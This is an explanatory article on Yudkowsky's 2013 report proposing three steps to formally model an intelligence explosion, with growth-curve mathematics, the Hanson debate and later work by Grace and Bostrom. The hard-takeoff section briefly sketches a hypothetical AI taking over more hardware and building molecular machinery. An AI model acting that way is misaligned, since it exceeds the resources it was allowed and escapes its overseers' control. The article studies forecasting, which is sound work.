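# "Three Steps Toward Formality": Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal for modelling an intelligence explosion

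## The question Yudkowsky wanted modelled

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which a machine designs a smarter machine, which designs a smarter one still, and so on, far past human intelligence. People have argued about it mostly in words. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a procedure for turning those arguments into explicit models, so that past observations could rule out some of the models.

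The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, published "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" as Technical Report 2013-1 while Yudkowsky was a research fellow there. In its April 2013 notice, *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released*, MIRI described the report as 93 pages long and its subject as an open problem in the institute's research programme. Yudkowsky last modified the report that September. Only about five pages, Section 4, "Three Steps Toward Formality", describe the procedure. A modeller would formalise each position in the debate separately, then fit the positions into a common framework, then attempt a single best estimate. Much of the report before Section 4 explains what there is to model and why Yudkowsky distrusted easier methods.

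### Good's thesis and the missing models

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

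Yudkowsky accepts the conclusion but treats the step to it as a quantitative question of whether a gain in intelligence produces enough further gain to keep the process going. He calls this unknown "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability improves when it is used to improve itself. The philosopher David Chalmers had identified much the same point in his "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

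Formal models of sudden acceleration already existed. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg reviewed more than a dozen and found that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. One of them, by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, closely resembles Good's loop. Let C be the effective size of the computer-science community, including both humans and machines, x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on AI. Then C′ = R·x, because the spending adds machines to the community, and (log x)′ = A·C, because a larger community improves computers faster. If A is set so that computing power per dollar at first doubles every four years, C reaches infinity after about four and a half years when R is 1, and after just over 21 years when R is 0.01.

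Even so, Sandberg reported "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". Solomonoff's equations treat machines as additions to the headcount and don't represent minds better than the ones that designed them. Yudkowsky has the same complaint about the economist Robin Hanson's 1998 model, in which computers running copies of human minds let the world economy double within months, but no mind is smarter than an existing human. Sandberg thought modelling an intelligence explosion might be the hardest problem in the field because it seems to require some way to bound what superhuman minds can do. Later work, such as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* from the research group Forethought, has filled part of the gap.

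### A uranium pile and the number k

Yudkowsky starts with a much simpler process that feeds on its own output, a nuclear chain reaction. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi and colleagues produced the first human-made critical fission reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. The behaviour of such a pile depends on k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces by causing fissions. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if k is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. Adding bricks raised k because a neutron then had more chances to hit uranium before escaping. Rods covered in cadmium foil lowered k by absorbing neutrons.

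Fermi had a rod drawn out of the pile six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level climbed and then settled. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down twenty-eight minutes later.

The pile was running at k = 1.0006. The reaction grew slowly because about 0.6% of fission neutrons are delayed, meaning they come out later, when fission products decay. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which fission releases at once, k was 0.9946, so the reaction would not have grown without the delayed ones. If prompt neutrons alone had given k = 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. In a nuclear weapon, k may be around 2.3.

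The outcome depends on how soon a return arrives as well as how large it is, and Yudkowsky applies both factors to AI. A system that gains ability by rewriting its own code can reinvest that gain sooner than one that has to wait for the next chip factory.

Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and the two cases differ greatly. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Nobody understood cognitive algorithms that well, so Yudkowsky hoped only for coarse answers, such as whether k is above or below 1. A rational agent also looks for ways around obstacles, while a pile of bricks cannot respond to a cadmium rod. That is why he put "microeconomics", the study of agents trying to get the most from their investments, into the title.

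### Fizzle, combustion, explosion

Yudkowsky then sets out three stances, a stance being one person's or school's informal position on whether and how fast an explosion would happen.

On the view he calls the "intelligence fizzle", k is less than 1. This view holds that for most interesting tasks in computer science, exponentially more computing power produces only a linear gain in performance, because the space of possible solutions is exponentially vast and the easy improvements are found early. An AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gets a return of log(w). Putting that return back into self-improvement raises the total to log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first three terms are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so the second and third already agree to three decimal places. On this view engineers might well build a machine equal to the mathematician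 John von Neumann, but a million of them would accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and people would remain cheaper.

The philosopher David Thorstad has since made a related case with data on hardware. According to a summary of his *Against the singularity hypothesis*, exponential hardware improvements have brought linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. But Yudkowsky's own chess figures also reflect better software. The Deep Blue computer had a rating of about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. Better algorithms added about 500 points with a fifth of the computation, though the comparison doesn't show how much programming effort this took.

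On the "intelligence combustion" view, k is slightly above 1. The world economy is already full of smart agents who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. On this view, agents running on silicon should not change that pattern. Any one AI would be small beside an economy of seven billion people, so AI would speed up growth gradually as machine labour became cheaper, and progress in AI would come mostly from the economy as a whole. Yudkowsky attributes this rough view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description as fair.

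*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects their blog posts from 2008, gives Hanson's side more fully. His test case is Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 he demonstrated hypertext, video conferencing and email years ahead of everyone else. If tight loops of self-improvement let small groups pull far ahead of the rest of the world, his team was very well placed to do it. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which a large community of builders and users accumulates. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's team differed from the rise of human brains in how quickly a competitor's output turns back into its input.

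That answer leads to the "intelligence explosion" proper, with a prompt k well above 1. Human evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so there is no sign that each gain in brainpower was exponentially harder to achieve than the last. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Throughout history, people have reinvested the gains from agriculture, science and computing, but they have never been able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the algorithms those neurons run. An AI could do all of that, so its growth should be well above the human curve. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the first system to sustain such returns improves its software or takes over more hardware, becomes able to design molecular machinery, and uses that machinery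 to build much faster processors. People in the debate call this a "hard takeoff" or "FOOM".

Yudkowsky admits that the single number k combines several separate disagreements. In Hanson's combustion scenario, the world economy doubles in anything from a month to a year, which few people outside this debate would call gradual. Hanson said the largest disagreement was over whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the probability of that below 1%, and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

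### Why not extrapolate the trend?

A forecaster could instead extend a well-measured curve. Yudkowsky's example is a conversation he had with the futurist Ray Kurzweil about Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Kurzweil's chart extended the trend past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to assume the old pace once minds that powerful existed. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence was exactly what would keep the trend going.

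Yudkowsky thinks this has the causation backwards. The eighteen-month doubling comes from human engineers solving problems of some underlying difficulty at human speed, so faster engineers should solve them sooner. Suppose the researchers run on the computers they design, and they double computer speed in eighteen months. The next doubling takes eighteen months of their own time but nine calendar months, and the one after that takes four and a half. These intervals add up to thirty-six months, when speed becomes infinite. In continuous form, if x is the research time the engineers have experienced and their speed is eˣ, then dx/dt = eˣ. The solution is x = −log(c − t), with speed 1/(c − t), which becomes infinite at time c.

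The roboticist Hans Moravec had already published a model of this kind and then, as Sandberg recounts, judged its exponential speed-up far too optimistic. Yudkowsky does not believe the numbers either, but he defends the direction of the result. He challenges anyone who denies it to draw a curve for how hard chips are to build that is steep enough to prevent an explosion. Either that curve wrongly implies that human engineers should have made less than exponential progress, or it has to turn steep exactly when AIs take over the research, which would be an unexplained coincidence. This argument has force only if thinking speed limits progress. Chip research also needs instruments and factories, a point Yudkowsky flags for separate treatment.

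Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique. In the 1970s many of them relied on the Phillips curve, an observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The observations came from a period when the US Federal Reserve was trying to hold inflation down. When it stopped doing so to lower unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the curve shifted. Robert Lucas concluded that a trend may break when the process behind it changes, and that a forecast for changed conditions should rest on deeper causes, or microfoundations. Yudkowsky regards AI that does its own research as such a change.

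### Hanson's case for the outside view

Experiments on how people forecast their own projects are evidence against this, and Yudkowsky (2010) describes two of them in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. In one, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people asked only for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In the other, Japanese students expected to complete essays ten days before the deadline but completed them one day before, as they said they had in the past. The "inside view", which reasons from the details of the case, did worse than the "outside view", which looks up how similar cases turned out.

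Hanson applied the outside view to economic history. In the model that Sandberg summarises, world output over two million years fits three exponential modes, for hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Each new mode was roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days, and Hanson's 2008 forecast was a week to a month.

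Hanson did not hold this as a law, and in the debate he gave the series a one-in-four to one-in-two chance of failing to continue. He also did not accept that his categories were superficial and Yudkowsky's deep. He argued that every comparison ignores some details, so a simplification should be judged by whether it has proved useful for the purpose. His categories came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tried them out over decades, while Yudkowsky's talk of "optimization" had no such record. He thought that new theories are very easy to invent, and that a distant future about which we know little is the worst place to try them for the first time. Years later, his blog post *Vet Abstractions* still gave reliance on untested abstractions as his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

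Yudkowsky grants that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. He replies that everyone who takes the outside view of this subject picks a different set of precedents. Kurzweil chose Moore's Law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and one commenter chose prophecies of a new world, which had a success rate of zero. People who disagree about precedents have no way to settle the matter, whereas they could at least compare rival causal models for simplicity and fit with the evidence.

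He also thought Hanson's caution biased the answer. He argued that a model that counts only copies of human minds leaves out faster, larger and better-designed ones, and that no number of chimpanzees could do the work of a human researcher. Hanson, who saw a draft, replied that every model leaves out important factors, and that omitting a factor doesn't imply it is negligible. Yudkowsky conceded this but maintained that the omissions in this case all lowered the estimate.

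Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about Moore's Law, because a trend that engineers produce gives little guidance to a world with very different engineers. But Hanson's objection applies to the alternative too. Nobody can observe "difficulty" or "knowledge" directly, and a modeller can choose curves for them as freely as a forecaster chooses precedents. Modellers need some way to constrain that choice, and the economist Michael Kremer's growth model shows that this is possible. It derives long-run growth from a cause, larger populations producing more new technology. *Phase transitions and AGI* recounts how Kremer tested the model by checking whether isolated societies that started with more people later progressed faster.

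Hanson had asked for such a test when he and Yudkowsky met at a conference in Oxford in 2008, suggesting that they see whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted existing growth curves. Yudkowsky wrote that the suggestion surprised him because it had never occurred to him that his view ought to yield quantitative predictions. Later in the debate, he sketched the core of the 2013 proposal in a hurried comment: any reasonable set of curves that fits the history of optimization so far will produce either a flat result or FOOM when applied to an AI that improves itself. Yudkowsky introduced the finished report on the web forum LessWrong as a "hopefully more coherent successor" to the debate.

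### What formality is for

Yudkowsky calls a theory formal if people can work out its consequences without arguing, even while they still argue about whether it is true. Euclid's geometry is formal in this sense, and so are many macroeconomic models. Those models also show the limits of formalizing a theory, since their equations are fully specified and economists still cannot agree on which models the evidence supports.

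Exact predictions are one reason to want a formal theory, but Yudkowsky expected few of them on this subject. He cared more that writing an argument as equations forces people to state their assumptions and reasoning, including parts they hadn't noticed, so that others can inspect them. Someone who claims that returns are logarithmic must say what is being invested, what comes out, and why the same rule did not stop human brains from evolving. Writing the equations may also show that a premise everyone found plausible has consequences nobody had noticed.

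Yudkowsky already believed in an intelligence explosion on informal grounds, so a model that agreed with him would mainly help in explaining the case to newcomers and outside academics. A model that showed he was "just plain wrong" would be far more useful, because it would change what he did. He did not expect to see one, and admitted that if he did, he would probably look for a mistake in it.

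## How to carry out the three steps

In Section 4, Yudkowsky gives two easily confused lists of three items. One lists operations to perform on an argument, such as writing it as equations. The other lists the three Steps of the section's title, which are stages of a research programme.

### Three operations on an argument

The modeller first writes the argument as growth curves, functions that relate cumulative investment to output. Each side may choose its own measures of investment and output, but the choice affects the curve's shape. For example, the number of scientific papers doubles about every twenty-seven years, but Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Scientific output therefore looks exponential when measured by papers and roughly constant when measured by change in the world. Once a side has chosen its measures, the rest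 should follow by calculation.

Next, the modeller states which curves the speaker thinks past observations rule out, and expresses those observations as numbers that can be compared with each curve. The modeller then writes down any remaining assumptions, such as how probable each curve was before the observations, how smooth it must be, and whether one curve must stay below another.

Yudkowsky doesn't take any stance through all three steps, but his discussion of human evolution contains material for each. The output is thinking ability, and the obvious measure of investment is time. However, early humans probably competed with their brains more than their ancestors had, so a million years may have brought more selection for intelligence than the same period had earlier. He therefore distinguishes returns on time from returns on cumulative selection. Brain size has grown linearly or somewhat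 faster over time, but the returns on selection could be lower than that growth suggests.

Yudkowsky connects the curve to history with a standard result from genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. He concludes that human brains could not have kept improving if the benefit of each new mutation had fallen steeply. He admits this may not hold if people strongly preferred clever mates, because even a tiny gain in intelligence could then have brought a large reproductive advantage.

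Yudkowsky also assumes that designing minds is never harder for human engineers than for natural selection, because engineers can plan ahead. Natural selection only had a long head start. This assumption is a constraint of the form "curve A should be under curve B", and a critic can now dispute it separately from the genetics.

### Two meanings of "logarithmic returns"

The equations need care. For example, Yudkowsky first wrote the fizzle argument, that returns on cognitive work are only logarithmic, as the sum log(w) + log(log(w)) + …, which he said would converge quickly. Commenters on *New report*, his LessWrong post announcing the paper, pointed out that this sum breaks down. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the terms are 6.9, 1.9, 0.66 and −0.42, and the next would be the logarithm of a negative number.

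The corrected paper uses the sequence log(w), log(w + log(w)) and so on, which does converge. But each return replaces the last instead of adding to it, so the amount invested never rises above about 1,007. In the thread, Yudkowsky offered a continuous version, y′ = log(y), which he considered more faithful to the argument. Here y is everything accumulated so far and y′ is its rate of growth.

This version never converges. Starting from 1,000, y grows by 6.9 per unit of time, and the rate doubles only when y reaches a million. Yudkowsky described this as basically the same as constant growth, and a reader who solved the equation found that growth is slightly faster than linear and slower than exponential. So "returns are logarithmic" can describe an AI that stops improving or one that improves forever at a nearly steady pace. Neither explodes, but the second eventually passes any level of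 ability.

The timing of reinvestment can make an even larger difference, as Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If ability grows at a rate equal to its own square and every gain feeds back immediately, ability becomes infinite at a finite date. If the gains feed back in rounds of fixed length, ability still grows faster than any exponential, but it remains finite at every date because only finitely many rounds can occur by then.

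### What each Step produces

In Step One, the modeller applies the operations to one speaker at a time. This produces a set of curves that could make sense of what the speaker says, along with the curves the speaker considers ruled out and the resulting prediction. Yudkowsky advises modellers to check their interpretation with the speakers, so if a speaker doesn't recognise the model, that is a sign that it has failed. The stance itself is in doubt if no curves lead to its conclusion, or if only curves with an unexplained bend do. Yudkowsky suspects that this would happen to the idea that AI will reach human level and then halt.

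In Step Two, the modeller combines the separate models by building a common set of curves from which each speaker's model can be reassembled. The modeller then makes a large table listing which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which observations seem to count against them. One row might contain the assumption that chip research depends only on thinking speed, the explosion that follows from it, and the objection that factories take time to build. The modeller shouldn't yet judge which stance is right. Step Two fails if it leaves out something important to one side. Hanson, for instance, expected many AI projects to share improvements, and a common model with a single variable for "the AI" could not represent that.

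The modeller tries to say what everyone should believe only in Step Three. This requires a model space (the whole set of curves and combinations under consideration) wide enough to contain something close to reality. The modeller gives each possibility a prior probability, with higher priors for simple and regular curves, then does a Bayesian update, multiplying each prior by the probability of the observations under that curve and rescaling the results to add up to one. Sampling from the updated curves shows how often each outcome occurs. Finally, the modeller changes details to see whether the answers change, and deletes parts of the model to see whether the remaining parts can predict them.

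The worst failure is a model space that contains nothing like reality. If growth turned out to be hyperbolic, heading for infinity at a finite date, and no combination of assumptions could produce a hyperbola, then updating would not have helped. A model can also be too vague. Moore's Law has been very steady, so if a model's forecasts scatter widely instead of reproducing that steadiness, its priors are too uninformative or it learns too little from the data. Yudkowsky thought that completing all three Steps would take a PhD thesis or a funded team, though people could do parts of Step One as smaller projects.

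### A worked example

Yudkowsky gives no numerical example of an update, so this one is invented and its numbers are arbitrary. Suppose y measures the ability of AI systems, starts at 10, and at first grows by 1 a year. Three people agree on this but disagree about how growth depends on y. One thinks it depends on the logarithm of y, another on y itself, and the third on the square of y. Each of the three resulting growth curves has a prior probability of one third. After five years, researchers measure y as 16.5, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1.5.

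| Growth per year | y after 5 years | y after 10 years | Probability after the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln(y)/ln(10) | 15.5 | 21.8 | 0.43 |
| y/10 | 16.5 | 27.2 | 0.54 |
| y²/100 | 20.0 | infinite | 0.04 |

(The probabilities add up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

The squared curve misses the measurement by 3.5, more than twice the standard deviation, so its probability falls from 33% to 4%. The other two predictions are only 1 apart, less than the measurement error, so the data barely distinguish them. By year ten they are more than 5 apart, and another measurement then would probably show which is better. But the squared curve reaches infinity in year ten, so if it were correct, that measurement would come too late to serve as a warning.

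Even the 4% depends on the assumption that gains feed back continuously. If they feed back once a year instead, on all three curves, the squared curve gives 18.0 after five years and about 61 after ten, and its probability after the same measurement is 26%. Step Three includes sensitivity tests to catch this kind of dependence on a detail that nobody thought to mention in the verbal argument.

The update is also valid only if the process stays the same, which is the point of the Lucas critique. If AI systems take over the research in the sixth year, the modeller needs an equation with human and AI research as separate inputs, so that it still gives a prediction when the mix changes.

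### Why not choose the best-fitting curve?

Yudkowsky would keep all the regular curves that match history and let the spread of their predictions determine how wide the forecast is. He rejects taking only the curve that fits best, y/10, and predicting 27.2 for year ten, because this method usually assumes more knowledge than anyone has. Nobody knows exactly how hard it was for evolution to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, so a model should not contain one exact curve for it. Some trends, such as Moore's Law, have been regular enough to fit tightly. For these, a Bayesian update will favour the curves that predicted the trend narrowly, and the modeller can see what assumptions are needed to get an equally narrow forecast of the future.

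Recent measurements of AI progress show how risky it can be to rely on a single curve. METR, a research non-profit, measures an AI system's "time horizon", which is how long a professional needs for the software tasks that the system completes half the time. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's figures for fifteen leading systems. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because METR fitted its curve by a different criterion. The S-curve's turning point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025.

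Ge and colleagues did not claim to have refuted exponential growth, and wrote that data alone cannot rule out either exponential growth or an S-curve. They turned instead to a causal model in which ability is the product of a base model's quality and its skill at step-by-step reasoning. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, later reproduced METR's plot up to May 2026, and it still showed exponential growth almost a year after the S-curve's supposed turning point.

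### A few yes-or-no answers

Yudkowsky expected even a good Step Three model to be useful for answering only a few questions, mostly with a yes or a no. The worked example suggests why. One of the curves is infinite at year ten, which makes the average forecast for that year infinite and useless as an estimate. But the model still supports a yes-or-no conclusion, that y probably won't become infinite by then.

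Yudkowsky did not expect modelling to reveal when an intelligence explosion would happen, because the date depends on too many unknowns. Moravec, for example, had estimated that a computer would need a hundred teraflops, or a hundred trillion operations per second, to match the human brain. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, several years earlier than he predicted, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky thought a model could still be useful if it showed that nobody can know the date, because people would then have reason to prepare for a wide range of dates.

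Yudkowsky expected a confident yes on whether an intelligence explosion would happen at all, because he thought history rules out most of the regular curves on which investment in thinking ability would not lead to one. This claim is central to his case, and he asserts it in Section 4 without any calculation. He does not list the curves, define "regular", or estimate what share of them history excludes. The genetic argument supports part of the claim, since it is evidence against steeply diminishing returns during human evolution. But returns could avoid diminishing steeply and still be too low to produce an explosion, and only a calculation could show how many curves of that kind are consistent with history.

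Yudkowsky said he would trust a Step Three model more if its argument also had a simple version, such as "Smart minds build even smarter minds," that gave mostly the same answer.

### Does intelligence have a scale?

Some readers of Yudkowsky's announcement doubted that anyone could even begin the three steps. One asked why intelligence should be measurable on a numerical scale, and another asked what the units of "optimization power" were. Without a scale, it means nothing to say that intelligence grows linearly or exponentially.

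Yudkowsky usually defines intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, meaning the ability to bring about preferred outcomes in many kinds of task with little computation. He concedes that this definition is hard to relate to historical records and suggests modelling observable quantities. He also warns against exact definitions that miss the point. Matt Mahoney, for example, had defined self-improvement as an increase in an isolated system's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that could produce the system. This complexity provably grows no faster than the logarithm of time. But the proof does not limit what an AI can invent, because an isolated machine can invent things without becoming more complex in that sense.

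Time horizons are an observable scale of the kind Yudkowsky wanted, but the same multiple can mean different increases in difficulty at different points on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between two and thirty minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

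Modellers can answer some yes-or-no questions before they agree on a single scale of intelligence, because the answer is the same on many scales. Chess ratings, which supporters of the fizzle view cite as evidence of linear progress, are logarithms of a player's strength. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, a steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. But if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm, so a singularity on one scale is also a singularity on the other. This isn't true of every pair of scales, since the average time between a system's errors can become infinite while its success rate only reaches 100%.

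### Different domains and scarce data

Returns may also differ between kinds of task, or between minds below and above the human level. Yudkowsky agrees that there is no single law of growth. He treats the different curves in the historical record as facts about different parts of one function with many inputs. A model of chess programs, for instance, would have separate inputs for computing power and the time programmers spent on the algorithms.

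This answers the objection for the range that people have observed, but nobody has data on minds far above the human level. A modeller can extend a curve that far only by assuming that it stays regular. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that whether growth reaches infinity depends on the entire curve, so measurements over a limited stretch cannot settle it without strong assumptions about the curve's form. Yudkowsky argues that a sudden bend at the human level would be an odd coincidence, but this argument is weaker against returns that decline gradually.

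With so little evidence, the priors may decide the result. In the worked example, the measurement favours y/10 over the logarithmic curve by only 1.25 to 1. Someone who started at four to one in favour of the logarithmic curve would still favour it by more than three to one. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Step Three might fail because data are scarce. He proposes starting with wide priors that favour simple curves, but he gives no rule for measuring simplicity, and a curve that is straight on one scale may be bent on another. The sensitivity tests can show how much the answer depends on the priors but cannot remove that dependence. He thought "Dunno" was the most likely answer early attempts at modelling would give to whether AI would "go FOOM."

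## What was done with the proposal after 2013

Yudkowsky left the modelling to other people. When he announced the report, he hoped it would inspire economists or "economically literate modelers" to take up its open problems.

### The call for researchers

The report ends with the qualifications Yudkowsky thought the work required. Candidates needed some experience of mathematical economics, or at least the ability to set up and solve differential equations. They also needed enough statistics to know that a model with many parameters can fit the past closely and still predict badly. Above all, he wanted people who would ask what an equation implied about the world. For instance, if an equation implied that linear gains in intelligence always take exponentially larger brains, they would ask whether that was consistent with the brain sizes of chimpanzees and humans.

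Yudkowsky also asked for people who knew the psychology of bias and had no preferred answer, and he counted a wish for neutral or uncertain results as a bias. They did not have to know the literature on the intelligence explosion, because there was so little of it that they could skim it later.

MIRI would fund a project only if the chance of learning something new justified the cost. It also set up a private mailing list for qualified researchers, who would see MIRI's own work on the subject first. One commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement proposed a small experiment to measure how much stronger a chess team is than its members. Teams of two, three and four players with known ratings would play individuals and one another. Another expected teams of up to five to gain almost in proportion to their size, and groups of a hundred or more to gain far less.

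### Grace's study of algorithms

MIRI traced one later study to Yudkowsky's report: *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), which collected evidence on how fast algorithms had improved. Katja Grace wrote it as a visiting researcher at MIRI, which released it on 2 August 2013, about three months after the report. She had been Yudkowsky's research assistant on the report, and one of the report's footnotes credits her with a point about prediction.

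By algorithmic progress she meant better performance from a fixed amount of computing hardware. Each field had its own measure of performance, and MIRI's *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released* summarised the results:

| Domain | What the programs do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | Find values that make a logical formula true | 5–15% a year in recent competitions |
| Chess and Go | Play against people or other programs | About 50 rating points a year in chess over four decades, and one handicap stone a year in Go over three; hardware explains roughly half |
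| Physics simulations | Calculate how physical systems behave | Roughly half of the improvement came from hardware |
| Factoring | Split large numbers into primes | The record grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades; hardware's share is unclear |
| Mixed integer programming | Find the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers | Some algorithms roughly doubled in speed each year on modern hardware |
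| Machine learning | Learn from examples | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, with faster recent progress on some vision tasks |

Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, but the rate of improvement varied widely between problems. SAT solvers improved by 5–15% a year, while the best algorithms for mixed integer programming doubled their performance every year.

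Some of these differences come from the choice of examples. People had picked out the physics simulations because their software had improved, and mixed integer programming had attracted attention for the same reason. SAT solvers also improved faster on problems that researchers chose afterwards than in competitions. In the LessWrong thread *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, one commenter thought Grace had mostly chosen fields where data were easy to get. Another pointed out that a 2012 web browser ran a standard test 134 times as fast as a 2002 browser on the same hardware. A third replied that much of this gain probably came from applying well-known techniques to a new technology, which takes time but is not new algorithmic progress.

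Grace's study contributes to the second operation on an argument, putting historical observations into numbers. It also bears on whether the early stages of an intelligence explosion would be smooth or jerky, a question Yudkowsky had listed as important for policy. Grace found that most algorithmic improvements were incremental and fairly smooth over a scale of years. This is limited reassurance, because people wrote those algorithms, and even smooth growth can be too fast to manage. Yudkowsky illustrated the second point with the uranium pile, whose behaviour is physically continuous but not smooth enough "for policy purposes".

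Grace's study did not formalise anyone's stance. Someone who believes in an intelligence fizzle could cite the diminishing gains in machine learning, although these have to shrink eventually because percentage accuracy cannot exceed 100. Someone who expects an explosion could cite the large gains from software, which need no new chip factories. Deciding between them requires knowing how much research went into each gain. Steady improvement in a field would mean steeply falling returns if research effort had grown tenfold, but not if effort had stayed constant. Grace's headline figures compare progress with time and hardware, whereas later researchers tried to estimate the returns to software research directly.

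Hanson saw an early draft of the study on the mailing list and discussed one of its findings on his blog.

### What MIRI concluded in 2014

The best evidence on how other researchers received the proposal is a February 2014 review of MIRI's 2013 research by Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. He wrote that one purpose of Yudkowsky's report had been to make it easier for other researchers to contribute. The report had "enabled" Grace's study, he wrote, but MIRI still had to commission it, and he knew of no one who had taken up the problem unprompted.

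Less than a year had passed, and Muehlhauser expected effects on other researchers to take several years. He also had no good way to measure them. MIRI's page for the report had received about 3,500 unique views, compared with 15,500 for his article "When Will AI Be Created?", but these figures did not include downloads of the report. Links from other forum pages are another rough measure. Only two posts and four comments are listed as linking to Yudkowsky's announcement, the latest from December 2022. One post was a MIRI fundraising appeal and the other announced Grace's study.

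Muehlhauser decided that MIRI should not itself run large projects in "strategic research", its name for work on how the future might unfold and what people could do about it. Instead, it should write up what its researchers already knew and describe open questions for others to study. Interviews with experts also seemed a better use of staff time, because each took only a few hours, while an in-depth analysis post took 10 to 60 hours.

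He thought it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to produce a 2:1 update on an important question such as the speed of takeoff, enough to move someone from 50% confidence to 67%. Yudkowsky had suggested that one thesis might be enough to complete all three Steps, though he never said how large an update it would produce.

MIRI itself published two other papers in 2013. One of them, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen's "Predicting AGI: What can we say when we know so little?", is about when human-level AI will arrive, the question on which Yudkowsky expected modelling to help least. It does not carry out any of the three Steps, and even if it did, it would not show that anyone outside MIRI had taken up the proposal. Muehlhauser lists it beside Yudkowsky's report but does not say that one led to the other.

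### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a much simpler formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the work that people and machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the work needed for each further unit of intelligence.

Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, restates this as dI/dt = A·O/R(I), where I is intelligence, O is optimization power, R is recalcitrance and A is a constant. Once the system does nearly all the work on itself, O is roughly equal to I, and everything depends on how R changes:

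- If R rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows at a constant rate.
- If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.
- If R falls in proportion to 1/I, intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date.

Suppose A is 1, and I and R both start at 1. At time 0.9, I is 1.9 in the first version, 2.5 in the second and 10 in the third. In the third version, I becomes infinite at time 1.

Someone building Step Two's common framework could use this formula, because many stances on takeoff correspond to some path for recalcitrance. But it describes only one system, so it leaves out Hanson's many projects. It also contains no observations, so it cannot rule anything out by itself. Bostrom did mention Moore's Law as a possible case of falling recalcitrance, but he cautioned that the chip industry had been investing more and more resources.

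Bostrom and MIRI were in close contact. Yudkowsky thanked him for feedback on the 2013 report, and MIRI's staff spent more than a hundred hours commenting on drafts of *Superintelligence*. Ideas could have passed in either direction, so this contact does not show where the formula came from.

### Two models that start from Bostrom

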